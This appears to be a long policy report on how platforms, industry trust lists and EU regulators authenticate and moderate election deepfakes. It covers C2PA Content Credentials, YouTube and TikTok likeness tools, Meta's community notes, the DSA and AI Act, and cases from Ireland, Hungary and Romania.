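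C2PA added an official trust list to its specification in January 2024, but until 2025 the list in use was an unofficial one that it maintained internally, according to C2PA (2025). A conformance programme opened in June 2025 to examine products and authorities, and C2PA froze the old list on 1 January 2026. Files signed under the old list still count as valid, but checking sites are supposed to distinguish them from files signed under the new one.

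The coalition's steering committee governs the programme and a task force runs it, according to Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), a summary of a talk by Scott Perry, who helped to design the programme. In July 2025 the committee's members were Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony, the advertising group Publicis and Truepic, which sells image verification. Adobe paid $27,000 for its seat. TikTok joined in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026). The BBC was the only news organisation on the 2025 committee, which included no election authorities, fact-checkers or civil society groups.

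The companies that make generators and run platforms also approve the rules for deciding which signatures those platforms will trust, which leaves the rules open to capture. Their committee could set requirements that a small camera maker or an open-source editing program can't afford to meet, and its members would gain from the reduced competition. A government could also press the American companies that dominate the committee to drop a certificate authority in a hostile country, and photographs signed there would lose their trusted status everywhere at once.

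There is no evidence that either has happened. The trust list is also less tempting to politicians than it sounds, because it covers products rather than people, and manipulating it would be an indirect way to steal an election.

Lists of people and organisations are more exposed. IPTC has added Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions, the Norwegian agency NTB and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ to its separate list of verified news publishers, according to its *Origin Verified News Publishers List*. Whoever runs such a list has to decide whether a ruling party's television station or an exiled opposition website counts as a news organisation. Voters could take a missing entry as a sign of forgery. World Privacy Forum warns of a milder form of this problem with Content Credentials generally, because a file's standing can fall merely because it lacks the data.

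For now, carelessness looks like a bigger danger than capture. When the conformance programme launched, companies declared their own compliance because C2PA could not yet check it. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed an early version of the programme and found that it certified products without technical review. They also found that approved checking software accepted files signed with certificates known to be compromised, that different programs gave different results for the same file, and that someone could alter certain parts of a file without detection.

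A forger with a stolen certificate could fake Content Credentials without breaking any cryptography. C2PA's claim that faking them is infeasible, because it would mean breaking today's cryptography, does not cover this case. Golaszewski and colleagues report that a later version of the standard and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone adopted some of their fixes. An election commission that plans to sign its own announcements should ask which version its software follows, and how quickly it could cancel a stolen certificate just before a vote.

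C2PA's agreements with companies include a dispute procedure, but a candidate or newspaper harmed by a wrongly trusted signature is not a party to those agreements. If C2PA published every refusal and removal from its trust list, with reasons, and gave a few seats to newsrooms and election bodies, it would address most of the worry about capture without slowing the technical work.

### Tools for finding copies of a face

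Platforms use labels to inform viewers about a clip and likeness tools to alert the person shown in it. YouTube launched a likeness tool in 2025 for the roughly four million creators in its partner programme, and in March 2026 extended it to a trial group of officials, candidates and journalists. According to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*, participants prove their identity, the software looks for their faces in AI-generated videos, and they review the matches and may ask for removal under YouTube's privacy rules. By July the tool was open to all adult users, according to AInauten's *TikTok is testing an AI likeness detection tool*.

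TikTok announced the global launch of its own likeness tool on 20 November 2026, 17 days after the American midterms and eight days before Taiwan's local elections. The company was looking ahead to 2027 votes in Italy, France and Greece. *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* (Kitson, 2026) reports that an outside company verifies the identity of applicants, who then receive alerts about suspicious videos and accounts and can report them to TikTok's staff.

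| | YouTube | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | All adult users since mid-2026 | Politicians, officials and accounts with many followers, in stages |
| What the user does | Reviews matches and requests removal | Receives alerts and reports violations |
| Who decides | YouTube, which weighs parody, satire and public interest | TikTok's staff |
| Removal | Not guaranteed | Depends on the staff's investigation |

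It is unclear how many followers TikTok requires, or whether a first-time candidate for village chief counts as a politician. YouTube's rule is fairer, since the typical victim in Taiwan's police figures was a neighbourhood politician. Neither tool would necessarily help Venn. YouTube describes its software as matching faces, and her recording is audio only.

These tools are much quicker to use than Taiwan's procedure because the candidate needs no police report and pays no fee. But the police report served as a finding by someone other than the candidate or the platform. A likeness match combines two software estimates, that the face is Venn's and that the video is synthetic, and the second can be wrong. If a genuine video of Venn turned up among her matches, she would be the only person outside the company who knew both that it had been flagged and that it was real, and she would have a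 strong incentive to ask for its removal.

YouTube has said that it will protect parody and satire, even of world leaders, and that its staff will weigh these exceptions request by request. This policy is sensible, and more generous than the California law that a judge struck down in the case of the Harris parody. But it leaves satirists dependent on employees who may not know their country's politics. Wei Chun-yu's talking carcinogen, for example, makes sense only to someone who has followed a Taiwanese cooking-oil scandal.

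When they launched their tools for politicians, neither company promised to publish how many requests it receives from them or how it decides those requests. Without this information, outsiders cannot check whether ministers get faster service than their opponents, or whether a party uses the alerts to find its critics. Both companies already have the information and could publish it after each election by country, type of office and outcome, without naming anyone.

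### Meta's move from fact-checkers to user notes

Under the programme that VERA Files and BOOM joined, outside fact-checkers rated posts and Meta decided how to act on the ratings, usually by adding a warning label and reducing the post's reach. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States and let users write corrections instead. Mark Zuckerberg complained that the fact-checkers were politically biased. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that they had rated too much legitimate political debate, and that a programme meant to inform people had too often become a way to censor them.

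The International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies the programme's members, replied that its members had never removed a post. That is true, but their ratings did cause Meta to limit the reach of posts, and the person whose post was limited may not care much who imposed the limit. The better reply is that Meta had designed those penalties itself and could have dropped them while keeping the checks. Meta had also barred fact-checkers from rating politicians' own posts, so the programme was never a defence against deepfakes that candidates published openly.

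Meta began with the software behind X's Community Notes. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's, and a note appears in public only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. X's published method predicts each rating as

*average* + *rater's generosity* + *note's helpfulness* + (*rater's viewpoint* × *note's viewpoint*).

The last term accounts for approval that comes from shared politics. If Venn's supporters all liked a note saying the recording was fake and her opponents all disliked it, the viewpoint term would explain the whole pattern, the note's own helpfulness score would stay near the middle, and the note would remain hidden. This protects the system from being controlled by one side, but it also makes the system weakest when a clip divides voters by party, as election clips tend to.

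In October 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading election posts on X for which volunteers had written accurate Community Notes. On 209 of them (74%), users could see no note. A 2025 study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of notes on X never appeared, and the rest took about two weeks on average. A few very slow notes can raise that average, so a typical note on a prominent post probably appears sooner.

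Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel (2024), in *Collaboratively Adding Context to Social Media Posts Reduces the Sharing of False News*, found that a visible note cut later reposts of a tweet by almost half and made the tweet's author much more likely to delete it. But they doubted that notes appeared soon enough to do much about the total spread. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no significant drop in engagement with misleading tweets after X introduced notes, and they also attributed this to notes appearing too late. By September 2025, Meta's volunteers had written about 15,000 notes, of which roughly 6% had appeared.

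Fact-checkers aren't fast either, as the checks in Taiwan and India show. But a professional verdict took effect once one organisation finished its work, while a note appears only if contributors agree, which may never happen. Meta also dropped the penalty when it dropped the checkers, so a post with a note keeps its reach. The two systems could run together, as India's Trusted Information Alliance has urged, with volunteers catching posts that a handful of newsrooms would miss.

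Meta's paid fact-checking programme lasted longer outside the United States, though Meta plans to replace its fact-checking partners there eventually too. At the end of 2025 Meta's Oversight Board was still taking advice on where community notes might be unsuitable. The timetable since then is unclear, so newsrooms such as VERA Files and BOOM can't hire for the next election on money that may stop before it. TikTok has kept paying fact-checkers, and in November 2026 it was funding Agence France-Presse and more than a dozen other organisations to check videos in several countries.

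### Speed and power without an outside judge

The best argument for platform-run authentication is that no one else has as much information or can act as fast. A platform holds the file as its user first uploaded it, before forwarding degrades it. It can see which accounts posted a clip together and who paid to advertise it, and once staff have identified one copy, they can find the rest automatically. Meta removed the second fake recording of Puma Shen just over an hour after receiving the request. Labels also appear under the clip itself, so they reach viewers, most of whom will never visit a fact-checker's website.

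That argument is strongest for public posts and weak for private chats. It is also about what platforms could do, and the audits show how far they fall short. The companies' interests help explain why. Google and Meta sell or promote AI generators and also run the platforms that are supposed to warn people about the results, and in Indicator's first audit both regularly failed to label output from their own tools. Careful review also costs money, and TikTok said in 2025 that better technology would let it cut moderation jobs.

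Platforms face political pressure from whichever party is in office. Zuckerberg complained in August 2024 that the Biden administration had pressed Meta to remove posts about the pandemic, and said the company should have resisted harder. Five months later, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the White House, Meta ended its fact-checking programme. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison, and when asked whether the change was a response to his threats, he answered, "Probably." Zuckerberg may have sincerely preferred user notes, but a company with lawsuits, mergers and tariffs to worry about can rarely prove that these concerns didn't shape its moderation rules. In India, the law itself puts pressure on platforms because they can lose their safe harbour.

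Outside the European Union at least, users who lose a dispute with a platform mostly have nowhere else to take it. Meta is a partial exception because its Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust, can overrule it on individual posts. The Board's best-known case on manipulated media began in May 2023, when a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden placing a sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest after they had voted. The clip was real but had been edited to loop so that the gesture looked indecent. Meta left it up because its rule covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying things they had not said.

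The Board agreed in February 2024 that the clip could stay, but it called the rule incoherent for ignoring cheapfakes and videos that show people doing things they never did, and it recommended labels over removal. Meta largely followed this advice and introduced its AI labels that spring. An outside body's review of one crude video had improved the rules for billions of people, but the review took nine months, and the Board hears only a tiny share of the complaints it receives. Venn's waiter, trying to restore a genuine recording on the Saturday before the vote, would have to appeal to the same company that had removed it.

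## The European Union: platform duties, regulators and a shared alert system

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, a user who loses a dispute with a platform can take it to a certified dispute body that the company does not run. The body normally has up to 90 days to decide, and its decision does not bind the platform. If Mara Venn's province were in the EU, the waiter whose genuine recording had disappeared could appeal to such a body, but the decision might come three months after the vote.

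Three groups do the rest of the work. Platforms decide what happens to a clip. Regulators check whether the platforms manage risks properly, and fact-checkers and civil society groups find suspicious material and send alerts about it. No public authority has the job of announcing whether a clip of a candidate is genuine.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA's election duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess how their services could harm elections, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against those risks. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce these two articles, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

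National regulators have a much smaller role. The *Report by the Digital Services Coordinator in Hungary* (2026), from the country's media and communications authority, NMHH, explains that the authority cannot order a platform to remove a post and has no power to identify disinformation. It can investigate only platforms based in Hungary, and none of the very large platforms is based there.

Article 35 also lists measures that a platform might take, including prominently marking generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble real people or events and falsely appear authentic. The wording does not mention AI, so it would cover a speech recut by hand, though not a real clip with a false caption. Article 35 introduces its list with the words "may include, where applicable", which makes marking a softer requirement than the clear obligation that O'Brien and Culloty (2026) describe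 in *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*. A company could leave a deepfake unmarked and argue that its other measures dealt with the risk.

In March 2024 the Commission published guidelines that apply these duties to elections. They recommend that platforms label deepfakes, direct users to official voting information, stop disinformation from earning money, and act against accounts that impersonate candidates. The guidelines are not binding, but a company that ignores them should be able to show that its own measures are equally effective. Coimisiún na Meán (2024), the Irish media regulator, told candidates that platforms should label deepfakes. It advised candidates who found one to report it to the platform, appeal there if necessary, and contact the regulator if the platform did not reply.

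There is little visible effect on what platforms did. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion moderation actions that Europe's eight largest social media platforms reported over eight months around the 2024 European Parliament elections. The reported patterns barely changed around the vote. The companies fill in the EU's database themselves, so they may have adapted in ways it doesn't show.

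### Marking and disclosure under the AI Act

The DSA covers a clip once it reaches a platform, while Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers the people who make the clip and the companies that sell them the tools.

Under Article 50(2), companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a form software can read. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses a generator professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. For obviously satirical, artistic or fictional work, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough. The Act's definition of a deepfake is wider than the one used for the other countries because it also covers convincing images of places and events.

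The AI Act's duty to disclose covers a political party but not a private person who makes a clip for non-professional reasons. If Venn's opponent had commissioned a clone of her voice, the Act would require the campaign to say so, but it would not require this of a hostile neighbour who made the same clip at home.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member governments, on 29 June, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*. The amendments came into force on 27 July, three days after publication (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They gave generators already on the market four more months to comply with the marking duty. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that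 the delay did not extend to people who publish deepfakes.

| Duty | Who must comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI output so that software can read it | Companies that provide AI generators | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Disclose a deepfake | People and organisations that use AI professionally | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark deceptive media prominently, as one possible measure | Very large platforms, under the DSA | From August 2023 for the first group |

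The last of these dates passed only days ago, so nobody has yet measured whether the older generators comply. Companies need not mark content already in circulation on 2 August, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, although the Commission recommends it where feasible. A fake made in July can therefore stay unmarked and reappear in a later campaign.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. The Commission published the final version in June 2026, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* reports, and adopted guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July. The code asks providers for several layers of marking, so that one may survive if an upload destroys another. This is sensible because platforms easily lose Content Credentials. Companies that break Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide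 turnover, according to the American law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

Fines are an effective threat against companies with an office and a bank account, but they do little against anonymous pages. National authorities also do much of the enforcement, so in some countries government appointees may have to decide whether to fine the governing party.

### How an alert moves

Fact-checkers and civil society groups that spot fakes can report them to platforms through a rapid response system for elections. The system is a commitment under the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a voluntary code whose signatories also include technology companies and advertisers. They first tried it in June 2024. Meta, Google, TikTok and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, take part, but X left the code in 2023 and does not take part.

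The alert system opens automatically four weeks before a European or national election and closes one week after it, according to the official rules of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation. Only the code's non-platform signatories and the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers, can send alerts. Participants are usually groups that know the country and its language. Neither the Commission nor any other public authority may flag posts through the system.

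A fact-checker who finds a suspicious clip reports it through the platform's ordinary complaint form and then through the shared alert system. The platform applies its own terms of service, not the fact-checker's verdict, and decides whether to remove the clip, label it, limit its spread or do nothing. It has made no commitment to act. The two sides can then discuss the decision in closed meetings.

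Several kinds of participant can report through the shared alert system, but they don't share control, because fact-checkers can't overrule platforms. Venn couldn't use the system herself, and it wouldn't be opened for her race for governor because the rules cover only European and national elections.

Results have varied widely between elections. EDMO counted 18 alerts for the 2024 vote, all of them answered. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin group that monitors elections, sent TikTok lists of suspect accounts during three votes in 2025. In Hungary, the Budapest research institute Political Capital reported material to three companies. *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

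| Election | What the groups reported | What the platforms did |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, June 2024 (EDMO) | 18 alerts to Meta, YouTube and TikTok | Removed or banned something in 12 cases |
| Germany, Romania and Poland, 2025 (Democracy Reporting International) | 482 TikTok accounts | Removed 394 |
| Ireland, October 2025 (O'Brien and Culloty) | 177 items on five platforms | Acted on 87 |
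| Hungary, April 2026 (Voltsichina and colleagues) | 1,739 items to Meta, 15 ads to Google, 105 accounts to TikTok | Meta removed 73%, Google and TikTok removed none |

These rates do not measure how well platforms recognise synthetic media. Most of the items were fake accounts, illegal ballot photos, prohibited advertisements or written falsehoods, and each group used its own criteria for what to report.

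### Ireland: the false withdrawal of Catherine Connolly

Late on Tuesday 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake RTÉ news bulletin appeared online. An AI version of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, was withdrawing, and an AI version of Connolly confirmed it. The Facebook account that posted it was called RTÉ News AI, which some viewers could easily have mistaken for a service of the national broadcaster.

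The clip was live on Facebook for almost 12 hours and drew almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). It also circulated on X. RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election* reports that copies were still on YouTube on Wednesday morning but disappeared later. By then Connolly had called the clip a fabrication, and the Electoral Commission, the independent body that oversees Irish elections, had urged voters to be careful with what they saw online.

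Accounts differ on who persuaded Meta to remove the account. The Irish Times reports that the company did so after another newspaper, the Irish Independent, contacted it. The Irish Examiner's *Malicious deepfake* credits concerns raised by the Electoral Commission. Both may have written to Meta that morning. According to RTÉ, an official pleased with the response told a parliamentary hearing that "we caught it within minutes of it appearing online". If so, getting Meta to remove the clip took most of the night.

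YouTube closed a similar account, RTENewsAI, soon after receiving a report. O'Brien and Culloty, who work for EDMO's Irish branch and ran the alerts, note that the account seems to have been active since early September, which means nobody stopped it in the seven weeks before it faked a candidate's withdrawal.

Authentication was unusually easy here and needed no detector, because Connolly could confirm that she was still running and RTÉ could confirm that it had broadcast no such bulletin. The case mainly tested how fast a platform acts on content that nobody disputes is fake. A twelve-hour overnight delay was probably tolerable on a Tuesday, but on a Thursday it would have lasted into polling day.

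Connolly won with 63% of first-preference votes. Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026) say in *Synthetic Influence* that the clip caused considerable confusion, and point to a fall in Connolly's support from 44% in one poll to 40% in another the day before the vote. That is poor evidence of damage, because the newspaper article they cite for the lower figure reported in its headline that Connolly had extended a commanding lead.

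The wider record of alerts is less reassuring than the Connolly case. O'Brien and Culloty report that the platforms acted on 49% of the 177 items. That figure includes 49 photographs or videos of ballot papers, which Irish law forbids people to share before the polls close, and the platforms removed or blocked all of them. They acted on 38 of the other 128 items, or 30%. Instagram had the highest overall rate, 59%, but acted on only 2 of its 17 items that did not show ballots.

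| Type of item | Reported | Acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Images of ballots | 49 | 49 |
| AI-generated election content | 26 | 13 |
| Other election disinformation | 85 | 13 |
| Harassment, incitement and political advertising | 17 | 12 |

YouTube acted on 8 of the 9 AI items it received, mostly by adding a label, and TikTok acted on 5 of 10. Meta and LinkedIn acted on none of the seven they received. An analyst trained in digital forensics had checked each AI item before it went to a platform. Most of the clips were of poor quality, so Meta may have thought they would fool nobody.

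The ballot photos had a perfect score because the law was clear and a moderator in another country could see the breach at a glance. Judging a claim that the government had barred candidates from standing takes some knowledge of Irish politics, which the platforms' staff often seemed to lack. EDMO Ireland sent TikTok five posts making that claim, with an authoritative source showing it was false. TikTok removed one and couldn't explain why it had kept the other four.

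A 2022 Irish law would let the Electoral Commission compel platforms to deal with election disinformation, but these powers stalled because of concerns at the European Commission, according to the Irish Examiner's *Electoral disinformation powers unlikely to be in place for presidential election*. They had still not come into force when ODIHR (2026), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, published its assessment of the vote. Jeremy Godfrey, who heads Coimisiún na Meán, told the same hearing that his office contacted the platforms about the Connolly clip to find out whether they had acted properly, not to ask for its removal. Any penalty was a matter for the European Commission.

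### Hungary: AI videos from the governing party

In Hungary the best-known synthetic media came from politicians. On 28 October 2025, less than six months before the parliamentary election, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's political director, Balázs Orbán (no relation), posted a 38-second video on Facebook in which Péter Magyar, the leader of the opposition Tisza party, seemed to say that he would cut pensions. The video had no AI label, according to Reuters. Magyar announced a criminal complaint the next day. Demény and colleagues put the views at 500,000 and explain that the statements had come from other people associated with Tisza.

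The administrator of a political Facebook page posted a shorter clip of Magyar on 4 November 2025, and hundreds of users reported it, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*. Meta left it up and decided that it didn't need an AI label, which the company's rules reserve for media that creates a "particularly high risk" of deceiving the public on an important matter. EFCSN (2026), the European network of fact-checking organisations, told the Board that this threshold is too high and that a reasonable risk should be enough. The Board took up the case on 23 April 2026, eleven days after the election.

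On 18 February 2026 the Budapest branch of Fidesz, the governing party, posted a realistic AI video of a girl waiting for her father, intercut with his execution as a soldier. Magyar protested the next day, according to Reuters' *Hungary opposition condemns Fidesz election video with fictitious execution scene* (2026). The branch's post and a copy on the party's main page had about 1.5 million plays by 10 March, in a country with 8.1 million voters. Many people reported the video to Facebook, but it was still there in May, according to NMHH. The party had presented the scene as a "nightmare" that a vote for Fidesz would prevent, so most viewers would have learned little from a verdict of "synthetic". The video was propaganda about a hypothetical war, and the platform's rules on deception fitted it badly.

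Paid promotion brought some of these videos large audiences. The National Resistance Movement, a group that supports Fidesz, spent more than €1.5 million on Facebook and YouTube promotion in the months from June 2025, according to The Sun Malaysia's *AI content spreads in Hungary ahead of 2026 elections*. One of its cartoon-style AI videos had 28 million plays. In autumn 2025, Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements anywhere in the EU to avoid new transparency rules. This let them remove an AI attack ad for being political, without deciding whether it was false.

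Voltsichina and colleagues followed four anonymous Facebook pages that tested this ban. All four aimed AI videos at one constituency near Budapest with about 76,000 voters, and together they ran 662 ads. One page, Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures"), attacked the Tisza candidate while pretending to support a small satirical party, which denied any connection. The page ran 121 ads for five videos, and Meta classified all of them as political.

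| Step | What happened with Kutyakalandok |
|---|---|
| Launch | The page starts several ads for the same video, up to 17 at once |
| Enforcement | Meta stops individual ads, usually after one to three days |
| Relaunch | The page starts a new ad for the same video on the same day or the next, in 111 of 116 cases |
| Result | At least one ad is running on every day from 20 February to 10 April |

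Meta's public library doesn't always show why an ad stopped, so some of the 116 ads may have expired. Even so, the page ran ads without a gap for 50 days. Its most successful ad reached more than 158,000 accounts, about twice the number of voters in the constituency. But Meta estimates users' locations, and some of those accounts must have belonged to people elsewhere.

By 28 February, Meta had removed ten ads for another video from a page called Nem a mi háborúnk ("Not Our War"). That day, a page created the day before began advertising the identical video. The new ad ran until 24 March and reached 76,831 accounts. Removing a copy is a weak remedy if the platform doesn't compare new uploads with it, and the technology for matching identical videos is much older and more reliable than deepfake detection.

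The Hungarian fact-checking outlet Lakmusz pointed out in *A mysterious page that flooded Facebook with ads* (2026) that the Not Our War videos closely resembled the Fidesz film. Nobody has identified who ran any of the four pages, and Voltsichina and colleagues do not claim that the pages had a common owner.

The rapid response system opened on 16 March, more than four months after the pension video and almost four weeks after the execution video. By the last week Meta was responding quickly, and on election day it answered within one or two hours. Google did not reply to Political Capital about 15 ads for a government petition, although they were substantially the same as ads that Meta had removed. TikTok found no violations in a network of 105 accounts and did not explain what it had checked.

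Hungarian institutions did not fill the gap. ODIHR (2026) noted during the campaign that several of them had taken on oversight of online activity and were acting independently. NMHH received emails and open letters about the execution video and replied that it had no authority over Facebook, which Meta runs from Ireland. A regulator with the power to judge campaign videos might have been worse than one without it, given who governed Hungary.

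Fidesz lost to Tisza on 12 April despite its heavy use of AI videos, which is a reason to doubt that such videos decide elections. EDMO's *Hungary's 2026 election* nevertheless predicts that others will copy the methods. In a late-March survey reported by Demény and colleagues, 73% of Hungarians said they had seen political videos they believed were AI-made, and 90% called the use of such videos in politics unacceptable.

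### Romania: a verdict on accounts

Election manipulation does not always involve fake clips. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in the polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election after a surge on TikTok. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence documents that described about 25,000 TikTok accounts becoming very active two weeks before the vote, and undeclared payments to people who promoted Georgescu. Two days later, after second-round voting had begun abroad, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

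Georgescu's own videos were mostly genuine, and authenticating them all would not have shown a fact-checker who was boosting them. That evidence was in payment records, account creation dates and the timing of account activity, which the platform and state investigators could see but journalists mostly could not.

A state can also act on such evidence too readily. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone. Romanian journalists had reported that a campaign paid for by a governing party ended up promoting Georgescu, which complicated the suggestion that Russia alone was responsible. On 17 December 2024, the European Commission opened a formal DSA case against TikTok over the election, which has no legal deadline for completion. Romania repeated its vote in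 May 2025, with Georgescu barred from standing.

### The Democracy Shield

In November 2025 the Commission presented the European Democracy Shield, a plan to coordinate the EU's defences against foreign interference and disinformation. The plan is not a law and gives no authority the power to decide whether a clip is authentic. Its main new body is a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, through which member states can share warnings if they choose to take part. The Commission also promised a protocol for handling major incidents under the DSA, an updated election toolkit for national regulators and more capacity for EDMO to monitor elections.

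The most important part for authentication is an independent European Network of Fact-Checkers, which would cover all the EU's official languages. A permanent network could examine a clip months before the rapid response system opens. It would also make fact-checkers less dependent on Meta, which is withdrawing from paid fact-checking.

Progress on monitoring is easier to see. EDMO now has a task force for elections and crises, which helped the Maltese team when it used the rapid response system, according to EDMO's *Ex-post analysis of the Rapid Response System during Malta's 2026 general elections*. It is unclear how many languages the fact-checking network covers so far, or whether it has handled an election. The network's independence will depend partly on who can cut its budget, because the Commission would be funding fact-checkers while also policing the platforms that receive their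 alerts.

### Too much removal or too little

Opponents of the EU's system already make that complaint. XpatLoop's *Facebook Blockade?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Csaba Dömötör, a Fidesz member of the European Parliament, called the rapid response system a "Facebook blockade" and election interference on Magyar's behalf. Brussels Signal objects in *Who is behind DSA's hunt for so-called disinformation in Hungary* (2026) that groups with EU funding get direct access to content moderators.

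Demény and colleagues acknowledge EU funding for their research, and some of them work for Political Capital, which sent Meta the 1,739 items. The code is less voluntary than it sounds, because since 1 July 2025 it has been a benchmark for judging whether a platform complies with the DSA, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation signatories publish their latest reports*. A company that ignored every alert would give the Commission a reason to examine it more closely. The rules bar authorities from sending alerts, but Meta gave 23 national election authorities a separate reporting channel in 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

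The best evidence of excessive removal comes from the groups that send the alerts. After the 2024 vote, EDMO called the high share of removals "problematic" and argued that platforms should add context instead, except in cases such as illegal content or imminent harm. It said that removing a post without explanation invites accusations of censorship. In Hungary, Lakmusz reported three Facebook pages for posting unlabelled AI videos of politicians, citing Meta's labelling policy. Meta removed two of the pages and did nothing about the third.

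There is much less evidence that the system suppressed one side. Euronews (2026) found no public evidence for a claim that Meta had censored Viktor Orbán, and Meta said it had removed none of his posts. TikTok's reports, which NMHH summarises, show that between November 2025 and March 2026 it removed four networks that helped Fidesz or attacked Tisza, and two that attacked Fidesz or Orbán. A platform that wanted to help Magyar would have had little reason to report the four removals alongside only two on the other side unless it was disclosing what it found. The accounts that Democracy Reporting International flagged in other countries did mostly promote right-leaning parties, but they impersonated politicians or party pages, which would break TikTok's rules whichever party benefited.

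The opposite complaint, that the system has no force, has stronger support. In Ireland the platforms did nothing about 90 of the 128 items that were not ballots. Six of these were versions of a quotation falsely attributed to a High Court judge. EDMO Ireland sent them to Meta with a fact-check by TheJournal, Meta's Irish partner, but Meta left them up. YouTube acted on none of the 13 disinformation videos reported to it, and it was sharing advertising revenue with the accounts behind nine of them. If the Commission's pressure were making platforms remove whatever the groups disliked, the platforms would have acted on far more of these items.

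Hungary's 73% removal rate is the only figure that might be evidence to the contrary. Meta had already banned political advertising, so many of the removals probably enforced its own rule. But it removed only 61% of the ads that Political Capital reported, which means that it removed other kinds of material at a higher rate. A critic could reasonably ask for a breakdown of that material by type and by the party it favoured, which Voltsichina and colleagues do not provide.

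Requiring platforms to obey every alert would fix the weakness, but it would also give private groups, some of them funded by the Commission, the power to remove election posts. Requiring platforms only to answer each alert would be safer. They could be required to give a specific reason within a day for acting or not acting, check new uploads against material they had just removed, and prefer labels to removal where their own policies provide for labels. After the vote, the signatories could publish every alert with its sender, the rule it cited, the party affected and the outcome. Under these rules, TikTok would have had to explain publicly why it removed one of five nearly identical Irish posts, and Fidesz could have counted how many of the 1,739 Hungarian items were its own.
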